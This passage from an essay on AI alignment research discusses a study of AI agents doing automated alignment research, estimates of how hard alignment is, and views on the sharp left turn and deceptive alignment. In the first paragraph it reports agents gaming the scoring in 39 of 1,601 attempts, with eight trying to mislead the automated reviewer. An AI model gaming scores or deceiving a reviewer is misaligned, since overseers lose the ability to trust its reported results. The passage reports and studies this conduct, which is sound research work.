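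Chen and colleagues name several things that could go wrong outside these conditions. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to measure, and the paper cites three real-world incidents that Anthropic investigated in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Other failures may appear only over days of work, which would make each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A researcher who wanted to cheat could also tamper with the scores. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer. They reported no methods from these 39 attempts.

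The study is good evidence that researchers can make progress on existing systems, as the prosaic rule claims, but it isn't evidence against starting with theory, since nobody gave the agents a theoretical problem. If anything, it gives human researchers a reason to move towards problems that don't yet have a score, because agents that cost about $4 an hour can do much of the work on problems that do.

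### How hard researchers think alignment is

The force of the objection depends on how much of alignment is the kind of work that agents can already do. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of possible difficulty that runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to put numbers on it:

| Problem | Estimated person-years |
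|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety so far | 3,600–27,000 |

These estimates are very rough, because language models produced them and two of the models disagreed about AI safety by more than a factor of two. Dearnaley takes 10,000 person-years as a middle value for the AI safety work done so far and guesses that this is 10–20% of the total. The total would then be 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, more than steam engines needed but far less than Apollo.

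P versus NP has taken less work than either, but it is near the top of the scale because it stands for problems that need an idea nobody has had. Dearnaley says that to put alignment there, it helps a lot to believe that much current work will be useless for controlling superintelligence, and that some abstract advance, which few people or none are pursuing, is necessary. Critics of prosaic work tend to believe the first, and theory-first researchers have often believed both. Dearnaley doubts both, because safety in most fields comes from adding precautions and fixing faults until the result is good enough. Cryptography is an exception, but Dearnaley expects AI to be more like aviation or nuclear power.

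In the essay, Dearnaley also questions the idea of a sharp left turn. People who expect one often assume that methods for shaping a system's motives will stop working once it is clever enough to understand them. Dearnaley offers a personal counterexample: Dearnaley has understood since adolescence that evolution installed human motives, and has happily kept them. But Dearnaley also admits to being only weakly aligned with evolutionary fitness, and has never become a sperm donor, for example. Soares could use the same life to support his own view, because the motives that survived Dearnaley's understanding were never quite the ones that evolution was selecting for.

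Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment, titled his recent assessment "Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem", and Dearnaley recommends it. MIRI remains more pessimistic. Dearnaley is more hopeful about the problem but still doesn't expect researchers to finish in time. Dearnaley wants the field to more than double its growth rate and, if possible, gain more time.
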